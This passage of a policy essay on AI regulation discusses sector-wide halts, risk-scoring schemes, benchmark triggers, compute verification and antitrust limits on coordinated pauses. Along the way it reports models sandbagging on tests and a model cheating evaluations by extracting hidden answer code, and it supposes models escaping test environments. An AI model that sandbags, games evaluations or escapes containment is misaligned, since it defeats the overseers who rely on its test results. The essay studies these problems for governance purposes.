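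The experts may matter most, because a regulator that can't check a developer's claims has to rely on someone else's judgment. But in such a small industry, many of the people qualified to check have worked for a developer or may want to. Capture can also make a regulator too lenient, so that it might never find that the conditions for a halt had been met. The risk of capture therefore hardly justifies leaving developers unsupervised, though it is a reason to control the regulator closely.

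Mehta also discusses the opposite danger, that the regulator itself is the threat. The government office that received developers' safety reports could use them to spy on what their models can do. It could force companies to help intelligence services or build backdoors into their systems, and it could punish those that fell out of political favour. Mehta thinks recent reversals in US policy show that nobody can assume the government's goals will align with safety. A hostile administration could come to control even a reporting system that developers join voluntarily.

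Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the data, collecting less of it, an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, court review, and sunset clauses. He accepts that these would only reduce the risk, and calls the remaining risk a limitation of any system with a central coordinator, including his own.

The risk of retaliation is real, since a judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. But this is a stronger objection to orders against single companies than to sector-wide ones. An administration that halted all frontier training to hurt one developer would also hurt the developers it liked. It might still favour them through exemptions or timing, such as by announcing the halt just after a friendly company had finished a large training run and just before its rival was due to start one.

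Safeguards of this kind may work even if judges and legislators are no more trustworthy than the officials they are supposed to restrain. Posner and Vermeule have criticised constitutional theorists for assuming that all officials want power and then relying on judges to solve the problem. But the Roman system didn't require the consuls to be more virtuous than the dictator. They had a selfish reason to resist appointing one, because he would take over much of their power. A legislature that has to approve each extension of a halt could restrain the regulator for similarly selfish reasons, at least when different parties control the two.

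Emergencies that never end are harder to prevent. Requiring regular renewal does little good if nobody seriously considers refusing it. Ackerman noted in 2004 that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration can last no more than a year, but a simple majority can renew it indefinitely. Similarly, in the United States, President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and annual renewals kept it in force for more than 45 years.

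Creating a reserve power might also encourage officials to use it in moderate crises. Ackerman raises this objection to his own proposal, and replies that terrorist attacks had become too frequent for countries to rely on judges to repair the damage to civil liberties over the following decades. His reply is weaker for AI, because there have been few serious incidents so far. But the government has already shown that it will improvise with older laws.

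A halt on AI training could easily become permanent, because the knowledge of how to build a dangerous model doesn't go away. The government should deal with a lasting danger through permanent rules that the legislature passes in the ordinary way. A halt can give legislators time to write those rules, and should lapse if they decide not to. People who think another training run could kill everyone will find that unacceptable. But if they can't persuade a majority of legislators after months of debate, extending the halt would mean restraining blameless companies indefinitely, based on a judgement that the public's representatives have rejected.

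## How would a regulator know when to act, and whether firms obeyed?

Officials can use a reserve power well only if they notice the danger in time. A legislature could let them act after an incident, when a model crosses a capability threshold, or when measurements show risk building up across several developers. It also has to give them a way to check that developers have obeyed. Checking is easier for a ban on large training runs than for limits on how developers use their existing models.

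### Incidents, thresholds and build-ups

Incidents are the easiest trigger to prove, because investigators have a victim, logs and usually know which model was involved. The most likely false alarm is that officials mistake a local error, such as one badly configured test, for a flaw in every developer's models. Waiting for a similar incident at a second developer would reduce that risk. But an incident trigger comes too late for any danger whose first sign is a catastrophe. It also discourages reporting, since a developer that admits a near miss might cause a halt to its own work and everyone else's.

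A capability threshold lets officials act before anyone is hurt, for example once a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. A false alarm is likely when a model passes a test but does much worse at real work. Officials may miss a danger if a developer keeps its best model in-house or avoids testing it. Models can also sandbag, meaning they underperform on purpose when they recognise a test.

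Even well-informed people may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading her colleagues' latest findings, that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A court reviewing an order based on such a threshold would also have difficulty deciding whether a model had crossed it.

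A build-up trigger depends on combined figures from all the developers. It could detect a danger that no single company would report, such as several developers giving their models much more freedom to act in the same month. It could produce a false alarm if capabilities were growing quickly but safeguards were improving just as fast. It might miss one reckless developer among several cautious ones, or a sudden jump between two readings. Bank regulators have used this approach for years, but no AI regulator yet collects the figures needed for it.

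### A bank buffer that grows in a boom

Macroprudential regulation targets risk that builds up across a sector rather than inside one firm. In a housing boom, each bank's mortgages look safe because house prices are rising, but prices are rising partly because all the banks are lending. An inspector who visits the banks one at a time may find nothing wrong.

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, created the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The buffer requires banks to build up extra capital in a boom, normally up to 2.5 percent of their assets weighted by risk, which they can draw on in a slump.

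Officials use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to setting the buffer. They divide total lending to households and companies by national income, then compare the result with its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero if the ratio is less than 2 percentage points above trend, and the full 2.5 percent if it is 10 or more points above. Between those points the suggested buffer rises in a straight line, so it is 1.25 percent at a gap of 6 points. Banks usually get up to a year to meet an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

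National regulators must consider the guide but can set a different rate. The Bank of England announced in 2022 that its buffer would rise to 2 percent, although the British gap was well below zero. The Federal Reserve has kept the US buffer at zero for years. One reason for this discretion is that the guide can be badly wrong, even though bank regulators have decades of data on lending. The economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap could be as large as the gap itself, because it takes years to see where the trend was.

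### Mehta's version for AI

Mehta adapts these rules to the models developers use internally, because the most capable versions usually appear there first and few laws apply to them. Reports of danger would go through a government clearinghouse, and risk scores would determine how tightly a developer must control each model.

Developers' own testers, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators could all report a dangerous capability, a model that evades control, a security breach or a hidden flaw such as a backdoor. The clearinghouse would rank each report by severity and pass it to specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. These specialists would have plans ready, such as cutting off a model's network access. In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports, and the Center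 for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, would assess them. Neither agency can currently make developers report, so Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot.

The clearinghouse would also look for links between developers, such as shared cloud providers, training data and test suites. If the same trick defeated the safeguards of two developers' models within one reporting period, that would count as a warning for the whole sector. This might have shown fairly quickly whether the break-ins of summer 2026 had a common cause.

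Mehta's main score, effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as freely as any system in the sector so far, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model. A very capable model in a sealed environment would otherwise score almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum reach score for such models in case the developer later connects them to users or other systems.

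The Capability Surge Index serves the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap in banking. It measures how fast total ECAR is growing across the leading developers, over weeks to a few quarters. Officials would also consider how fast benchmark scores were rising and whether models had crossed thresholds in tests of dangerous capabilities. They would tighten controls across the sector during a surge and relax them afterwards. As in banking, they could depart from the index but would have to explain publicly why they had done so.

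The index would cover "systemically important AI institutions", developers whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the AI sector. Designation could depend on a developer's capabilities, its share of computing power or how many other systems rely on it. The index copies the list of banks whose collapse would threaten the financial system. It would put the strictest requirements on the largest developers and spare small and open-source projects most of the paperwork.

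The index scores autonomy and reach against the current leader, so it could hide a build-up that affects every developer equally. If all developers' models became twice as autonomous in a year, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and total ECAR would grow only as fast as training compute. Officials would then have to rely on the benchmark scores to notice the change. Mehta nonetheless considers the moving standard an advantage.

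### Scoring an imaginary model

Mehta's worked example is Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one designated developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools but can't release code by itself, so its autonomy score is 0.70. Its reach score is 0.15, because only staff use it but it can write to a system that feeds code into products:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

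The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X seems to fall below it. But the developer has disclosed only some of the tools the model can use, which leaves the scores uncertain. The regulator therefore uses the highest plausible values, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

That puts Model X in the strictest tier, so the developer has a reason to disclose more.

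The next score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers depend on the developer or have limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
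| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Models in the strictest tier need 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The government institute could make up the difference with another 1,030 hours at its present level of access, or 412 if the developer gave it full access.

The last score, for alignment robustness, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it becomes less reliable on long tasks. The developer would have to restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing to product code until an independent audit. The developer would also have to let outsiders evaluate the model and could not give it new users or tools, but could still train its next model.

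The weights and thresholds in this example are illustrative. Nobody has calibrated them, and the paper reports no experiments. Mehta acknowledges that AI differs from banking in several ways. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but they have no similar way to check a model's capabilities. A central bank can lend to banks in trouble, whereas nobody could easily undo the spread of a misaligned model. Developers would also try to manipulate their scores, as banks did with their risk weights. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit this.

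He raises the objection that his ratios and tiers might look rigorous without being so, and give false assurance. He answers that pilot exercises would calibrate the metrics or prove them wrong. That is a reasonable plan for a pilot, but until someone carries it out, the scores are a poor basis for compelling anyone.

### Could today's measurements support a trigger?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

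The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how its cheating was scored. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. If a law had restrained every developer once a model reached 24 hours, whether the restraint took effect would have depended on how METR treated cheating.

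A change of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR (2026) updated its test suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A trigger set at a doubling time of 100 days would have gone off without any change in the models. METR (2026) also found in March that reasonable alternative statistical curves cut recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that it was unclear in April whether progress had sped up at all, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

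By November METR had better evidence, after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

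Someone relying on public information could easily have missed this acceleration. thezvi points out that it is much clearer when the data include models Anthropic has not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An index based mainly on compute might therefore have missed the acceleration too, unless its compute figure also accounted for better training methods.

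But outsiders can't fully check METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but a regulator would need a way to show such evidence to a court in private, and perhaps to other developers' lawyers.

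The findings also cover only one company. METR (2025) has planned to combine its assessments of individual developers into assessments of the whole industry, which is closer to what a build-up trigger would require. For now, coverage depends on METR's limited staff and on what developers agree to share. The newest model evaluation listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is of Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, and none is listed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Another group tested Astra on tasks it had to do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon on these tasks between 8 minutes and an hour, a wide range because the model had nearly reached the upper limit of what the tests could measure.

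Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress, because internal data from OpenAI and Google show that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. METR also says its tasks are tidier than most real work. A benchmark-based trigger meant to detect fully automated research might therefore go off too early. One for hacking might be more accurate, because the goal is often clear and success is easy to check.

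Current measurements are too imprecise to trigger a halt automatically. They put Anthropic's progress at 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace, so officials couldn't be confident that it had reached even 1.5 times. The evidence would still justify a milder step, such as requiring every developer to hand over test results for its unreleased models. Those results would also improve the next measurement.

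### What records and inspections can show

Suppose officials ordered all developers to stop training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors could check large data centres through usage reports and, eventually, inspections. For example, he describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with a training run that the developer hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.

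| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Whether the developer has another site |
| Computing records | The most work a developer's chips could have done | What the work was for, or whether the records are complete |
| Cloud providers' reports | Who rented many chips, and for how long | What happens in developers' own data centres |

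Computing records are better at ruling out a violation than at proving one. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at full speed for 30 days, 10,000 of these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for a banned run. A developer with 100,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ in the same period. The records alone would not show whether it had used them for one banned run, for several smaller ones, or to answer customers' questions.

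A large training run is still fairly hard to hide, because it usually keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks or months. Running a model, known as inference, is easier to hide, since a developer can spread the many separate requests across different sites. But developers now often train a model by having it attempt the same problems many times and learn from the successes. Much of that training consists of inference, so the distinction is becoming less clear.

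Counts of training operations also don't capture what a model gains from extra inference, as with o1-mini. In an example from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation on each question. A developer could therefore obey a halt and still get better results from its existing models.

Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but these work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill at evading controls. Cloud providers can check the identity of a customer who rents a huge cluster for months. Checking millions of small automated requests is much harder and would intrude on users' privacy.

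Amodei has proposed that developers wait before using a new model to help build its successors. This wait would be especially hard to enforce because whether it applies depends on what the model is being used for. Computing records would look much the same whether engineers were using the model to improve a training method or to fix a website. Officials would need to see the requests engineers send to the model, or have evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

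### Developers abroad and models already public

A government has less leverage over developers abroad, but most of them still need advanced chips. Belfield proposes exporting such chips only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI meets an international standard. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, which makes the chain more concentrated than the supply of nuclear material. American cloud companies could also report large computing jobs they run for foreign customers.

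These measures would slow some foreign developers, but chips already abroad would keep working, and China makes its own. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be less effective if better algorithms, or training across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres. Ansari found that none of the twenty methods for inference was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. The United States could not be sure that Chinese developers had stopped unless China let somebody check.

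Published weights are even harder to control, because an order to the original developer doesn't cover other people's copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it a little more. Officials could order cloud companies and hosting sites to stop offering the model. That would restrict large-scale use, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a small model on a home computer.

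How much this weakens a halt depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about a year in November 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. It used different methods for the two estimates, and neither covers 2026 models. Both compare released models, so the best open model probably trails Anthropic's unreleased models by more than these estimates suggest.

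If open models were three months behind the best American ones and foreign developers carried on, a six-month halt in the United States could end with an open model ahead of any American one. Open developers might also slow down, though, because some of them train on closed models' answers. Officials would need a current estimate of the gap for the specific danger that worried them before deciding how long a halt could usefully last, since an open model that trails in general ability may already match closed models at hacking.

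## How could one law combine both tiers?

A single law could penalise one developer for its own breach and also let officials restrain every developer when a danger may be common to all of them. The main bills before Congress lack the second power. Adding it would involve about ten drafting choices, most of which require a tradeoff between acting quickly and protecting companies that have broken no rule.

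### Whom the law covers

A computing threshold suits a halt because it covers newcomers and applies to the activity that worries officials. But people can count operations differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count the repeated work when a training run fails and has to restart from an earlier point. Suppose a run needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a fault forces the developer to repeat 3 × 10²⁵ of them. The run is under California's threshold if the repeated work doesn't count, but over it if the work does count, because the total is then 1.1 × 10²⁶.

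A spending threshold is easier to administer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators would have to revise it less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It also suits dangers that come from how a company works. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in procedure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of what its maker does next.

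A financial test can miss a newcomer that spends little or a well-funded laboratory with no customers. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Legislators could also define the class by what models can do. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a ban targets the danger directly, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

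Finally, officials could designate companies by name. That would let them include a business that a formula would miss, such as a testing firm whose faulty environment several developers use. But a list leaves out newcomers, and a company on it could complain of victimisation.

The best combination is probably a spending threshold for everyday duties, an activity-based definition for sector-wide orders, and designation for unusual suppliers. The law should also let each order apply to a narrower group within the class. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, changes to the coverage thresholds take effect at least 180 days after publication, which would be too slow in an emergency.

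### Who decides, and whether milder steps come first

A minister can act within hours and answers to the public, but may favour friendly companies. An independent commission is harder to pressure but slower to decide. A judge offers the most protection. In September, Senate negotiators were debating whether to involve federal courts when the government wants to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Their proposal would also let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

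An agency should probably decide on sector-wide orders, because judges are better at deciding what one company did than at predicting what a training method might do at five. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. For an order that stops every developer, the law could require this technical official to agree in writing, though a timid or captured official could then block a necessary order.

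A law could require officials to try milder measures before they use the reserve power, but let them skip a step if they explain in writing why it would fail or take too long. Trying milder measures first would help the government in court and reward cooperation. Without this exception, a developer could delay action by partly complying with each step, and officials might respond too late to urgent dangers.

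### What officials may order, and for how long

A short list of permitted measures makes the power predictable, while a phrase such as "any proportionate action" lets officials respond to a danger nobody foresaw. The phrase also invites the argument that Congress never authorised a halt. If legislators want a halt to be possible, they should say so, and list the steps below it:

- reporting particular facts, or running a particular test, by a deadline;
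- adopting a safeguard, such as isolating hacking tests;
- limiting how a developer uses its most capable models internally;
- pausing one kind of training;
- halting all training above a threshold.

Each step should require stronger evidence than the one before it. A duty to run a test is a light burden, so reasonable suspicion could be enough to impose it. A full halt should require a written finding that nothing narrower would work.

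Short time limits force officials to re-examine the evidence, but a developer can wait out a 30-day order without fixing anything. The law could therefore combine a time limit with conditions for lifting the order early. Orders under the FRONTIER Act must state the criteria for lifting them and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The bill also forbids a second provisional order on essentially the same facts, so that a Secretary cannot issue one 45-day order after another, and a sector-wide power needs the same rule.

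### Hearings, courts and the legislature

A hearing before an order catches mistakes, but advance warning might lead a developer to rush a training run to completion. The law could give developers 48 hours to comment in writing before an order, unless even that delay would be dangerous, and require hearings after it. One joint hearing could address whether the danger exists. Each developer would then need its own hearing only on whether the danger applies to it.

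The law should specify how closely courts review an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could set aside a final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, which mainly means that the Secretary ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason. Suing would not suspend the order, but the court would have to set a timetable within ten days. These terms would also suit a sector-wide order. So would the bill's choice of a single court, because conflicting rulings could let some developers keep training while their competitors had to wait. However, a poorly supported order may survive such deferential review.

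Legislators may want to cancel an order themselves. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled out a simple legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress can cancel an order only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress could get much the same control by making every sector-wide order lapse after, say, 60 days unless Congress extends it. The halt would then end if Congress did nothing, which protects developers but is risky if Congress is merely deadlocked.

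### Compensation and exemptions

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides no compensation. If a halt costs the government nothing, officials have little reason to end it promptly. But full compensation would pay developers for not doing something dangerous and might deter officials from acting at all. A compromise would cover only the cost of financing idle equipment, starting after the first few months. A developer that owes $10 billion at 6 percent interest pays about $150 million in interest over 90 days, which is enough for a finance ministry to question the halt.

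An exemption lets a developer continue if it proves that the danger doesn't apply to it. This spares some blameless companies and rewards developers that keep good safety records. But the richest developers will probably assemble the evidence fastest, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks a flaw. Officials should have to answer exemption requests by a deadline, and the 14 days that the FRONTIER Act sets for requests to lift an order would be reasonable here too.

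### How the tiers connect

A developer that disobeys a sector-wide order should face individual sanctions for that breach, but the order itself should not imply that any developer it covers has done something wrong. The statute could say so expressly and forbid anyone to cite the order as proof of negligence in a lawsuit, though litigants could still rely on the underlying facts.

| | Individual sanction | Sector-wide order |
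|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One developer's breach | A serious danger that several developers may share |
| Finding | What that developer did | What could happen if developers carry on |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not, or higher for a crime | Good evidence of a serious risk, even if harm is unlikely |
| Meaning for the company | It was at fault | None about fault |

The law would need a different standard of proof for each tier. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a common training method will cause a disaster. That is ample reason to suspend its use. But regulators should not fine a developer when there is only a 30 percent chance that it broke a rule. If one standard covered both tiers, the legislature would have to choose between punishing companies on suspicion and waiting to act until a disaster was more likely than not.

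Separate triggers also keep one tier from undermining the other. If any breach could trigger a halt, careful developers could be stopped because of the most careless one. If a halt implied guilt, developers would have more reason to hide near misses, and officials who couldn't prove a breach might be tempted to use the reserve power in place of a fine.

Penalties for disobeying an order raise a further problem, because a court may later annul the order. The FRONTIER Act would stop a developer from disputing a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it, so the developer would have to bring its own challenge. This discourages companies from disobeying an order in the hope that it is unlawful, but a fair law should also specify whether a developer gets its fine back if a court annuls the order.

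### Five developers, four designs

In a hypothetical sector of five developers, A skipped an outside audit that its published safety framework had promised, but its models are sound. B and C have broken no rules, but they use a training method that teaches models to get around security barriers. D and E have no breaches or flaws.

On day 0, B's model escapes from a test. Officials suspect its training but can't yet say which part is to blame or who else has the same problem. Unless somebody stops C, its model will escape on day 20. B and C will repair the flaw during any halt. The four designs work as follows:

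- **Fines only.** Officials can penalise breaches and nothing else.
- **Developer-by-developer emergency orders.** Officials can stop a developer within a day once they have evidence about its own models.
- **A sector-wide reserve power with exemptions.** After 48 hours for comments, officials stop everyone's training on day 3. A, D and E prove they are unaffected and restart 14 days later.
- **An automatic statutory pause.** All frontier training stops for 90 days as soon as models from two developers escape in the same way.

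The table shows how many company-days of work are stopped in the first 120 days, so two companies that each stop for ten days add up to 20. In all four designs, A also pays a fine after a hearing.

| Design | Who must stop, and when | Hearing about the stop | Days of training with the flaw | Days of needless stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | Nobody | None needed | 240 | 0 |
| Individual orders | B on day 1, C on day 21 | One for each, afterwards | 22 | 0 |
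| Reserve power with exemptions | All five on day 3 | Written comments before, hearings afterwards | 6 | 42 |
| Automatic pause | All five on day 20 | None | 40 | 270 |

If the law allows only fines, the government punishes the company whose models are sound and leaves the dangerous models running. Individual orders stop exactly the right companies, but C trains with the flaw for three weeks while B, which has the same flaw, falls behind. The reserve power is the fastest way to stop C, but it also stops three companies that did nothing to cause the danger. The automatic pause works surprisingly badly, because it can't start until a second model escapes, and then it holds A, D and E for three months even if they can show on the first morning that their models are safe. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on an official, who might be too timid to start it or might favour some companies.

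A law with both tiers could stop B on day 1 and everyone else on day 3. That leaves only four company-days of flawed training, 18 fewer than individual orders alone, but only because the officials were right to suspect a shared flaw. If B alone had the flaw, the sector-wide order would prevent no flawed training, and A, C, D and E would each stop needlessly for 14 days, a total of 56 company-days. If the chance of a shared flaw is even, the order prevents 9 days of flawed training on average and causes 49 days of needless stoppage, or just over 5 for each day prevented. With a one-in-ten chance, it causes about 30 for each day prevented. Officials could reasonably accept either ratio if the danger was catastrophic, but they should know how much needless stoppage to expect.

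A less disruptive measure may exist. Suppose that on day 3 officials order every developer to run the same test and report by day 10, and on day 10 they send C an individual order. The flawed training then totals 11 days, and nobody stops needlessly. So if a quick and reliable test exists, a sector-wide duty to test, followed by individual orders, is probably better than a sector-wide halt. Without such a test, a halt is more useful, but exemptions hardly work because D and E can't prove they qualify.

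Suppose a good test wrongly clears a flawed model one time in ten. If B and C both apply for exemptions for flawed models, the chance that at least one is cleared is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, assuming the errors are independent. They might not be independent if the flaw also helped models recognise tests, in which case both could be cleared.

A's exemption is a good check on whether officials are keeping the tiers apart. A's models are as sound as D's, so A should restart on the same day as D and pay its fine separately, even though officials may be annoyed with A over the audit and want to make it wait.

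### Why can't the developers simply agree to stop?

If the five developers arranged the same halt among themselves, they might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn a pact between competitors to limit output without hearing a justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as such a pact. Features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and consequences for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A losing developer could owe three times the damage it caused.

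Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but few company lawyers would want to test that in court.

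A government order avoids most of this antitrust risk, because obeying one isn't a conspiracy. But the government has to make the decision itself. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court let California restrict raisin sales to keep prices up, because the restraint came from the state. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), it struck down a Californian scheme in which wine producers set prices and the state merely enforced them. A state law that let developers choose their own pace and then made it compulsory would resemble the wine scheme and might fail for the same reason.

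European law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including limits on technical development, but it exempts some that bring benefits and share them fairly with consumers. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines cooperation between AI developers under these rules and suggests ways to reduce conflicts with them. A pause that included every leading developer would still have trouble qualifying for the exemption, which doesn't cover agreements that let companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

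### When an exemption might do instead

Congress could instead protect voluntary coordination. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July that would let developers share information about serious AI security risks and coordinate delays in development or release. The risks listed in the bill include a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, developers would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The department could still ask a court to stop them. The article calls abuse highly unlikely, but its authors' organisation advised the sponsors. The proposal is now part of the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI,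 Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but by October AI companies had sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

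B could probably warn C about the flaw today without an antitrust exemption, but all five developers would take a real legal risk by agreeing to stop training. OpenAI says it can discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without an exemption, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Neither seems to be talking about an agreement to stop training. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information covers technical details of threats, and doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says existing statutory protections are only partial.

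An exemption is a sensible alternative when every important developer already wants to stop, the danger is specific and the delay is short. It could also help if Congress can't pass a mandate. It doesn't work against a developer that refuses to join, and in the five-developer case, D and E would have a commercial reason to refuse. It also gives the public little say. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

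A combined law could let developers use the exemption before officials turn to the reserve power. Developers would get a few days to agree on a common response under the Justice Department's supervision, and officials could order one if any developer stayed out. The exemption for that response should end when the order begins, so that the companies can't continue a private pact after officials lift the halt.
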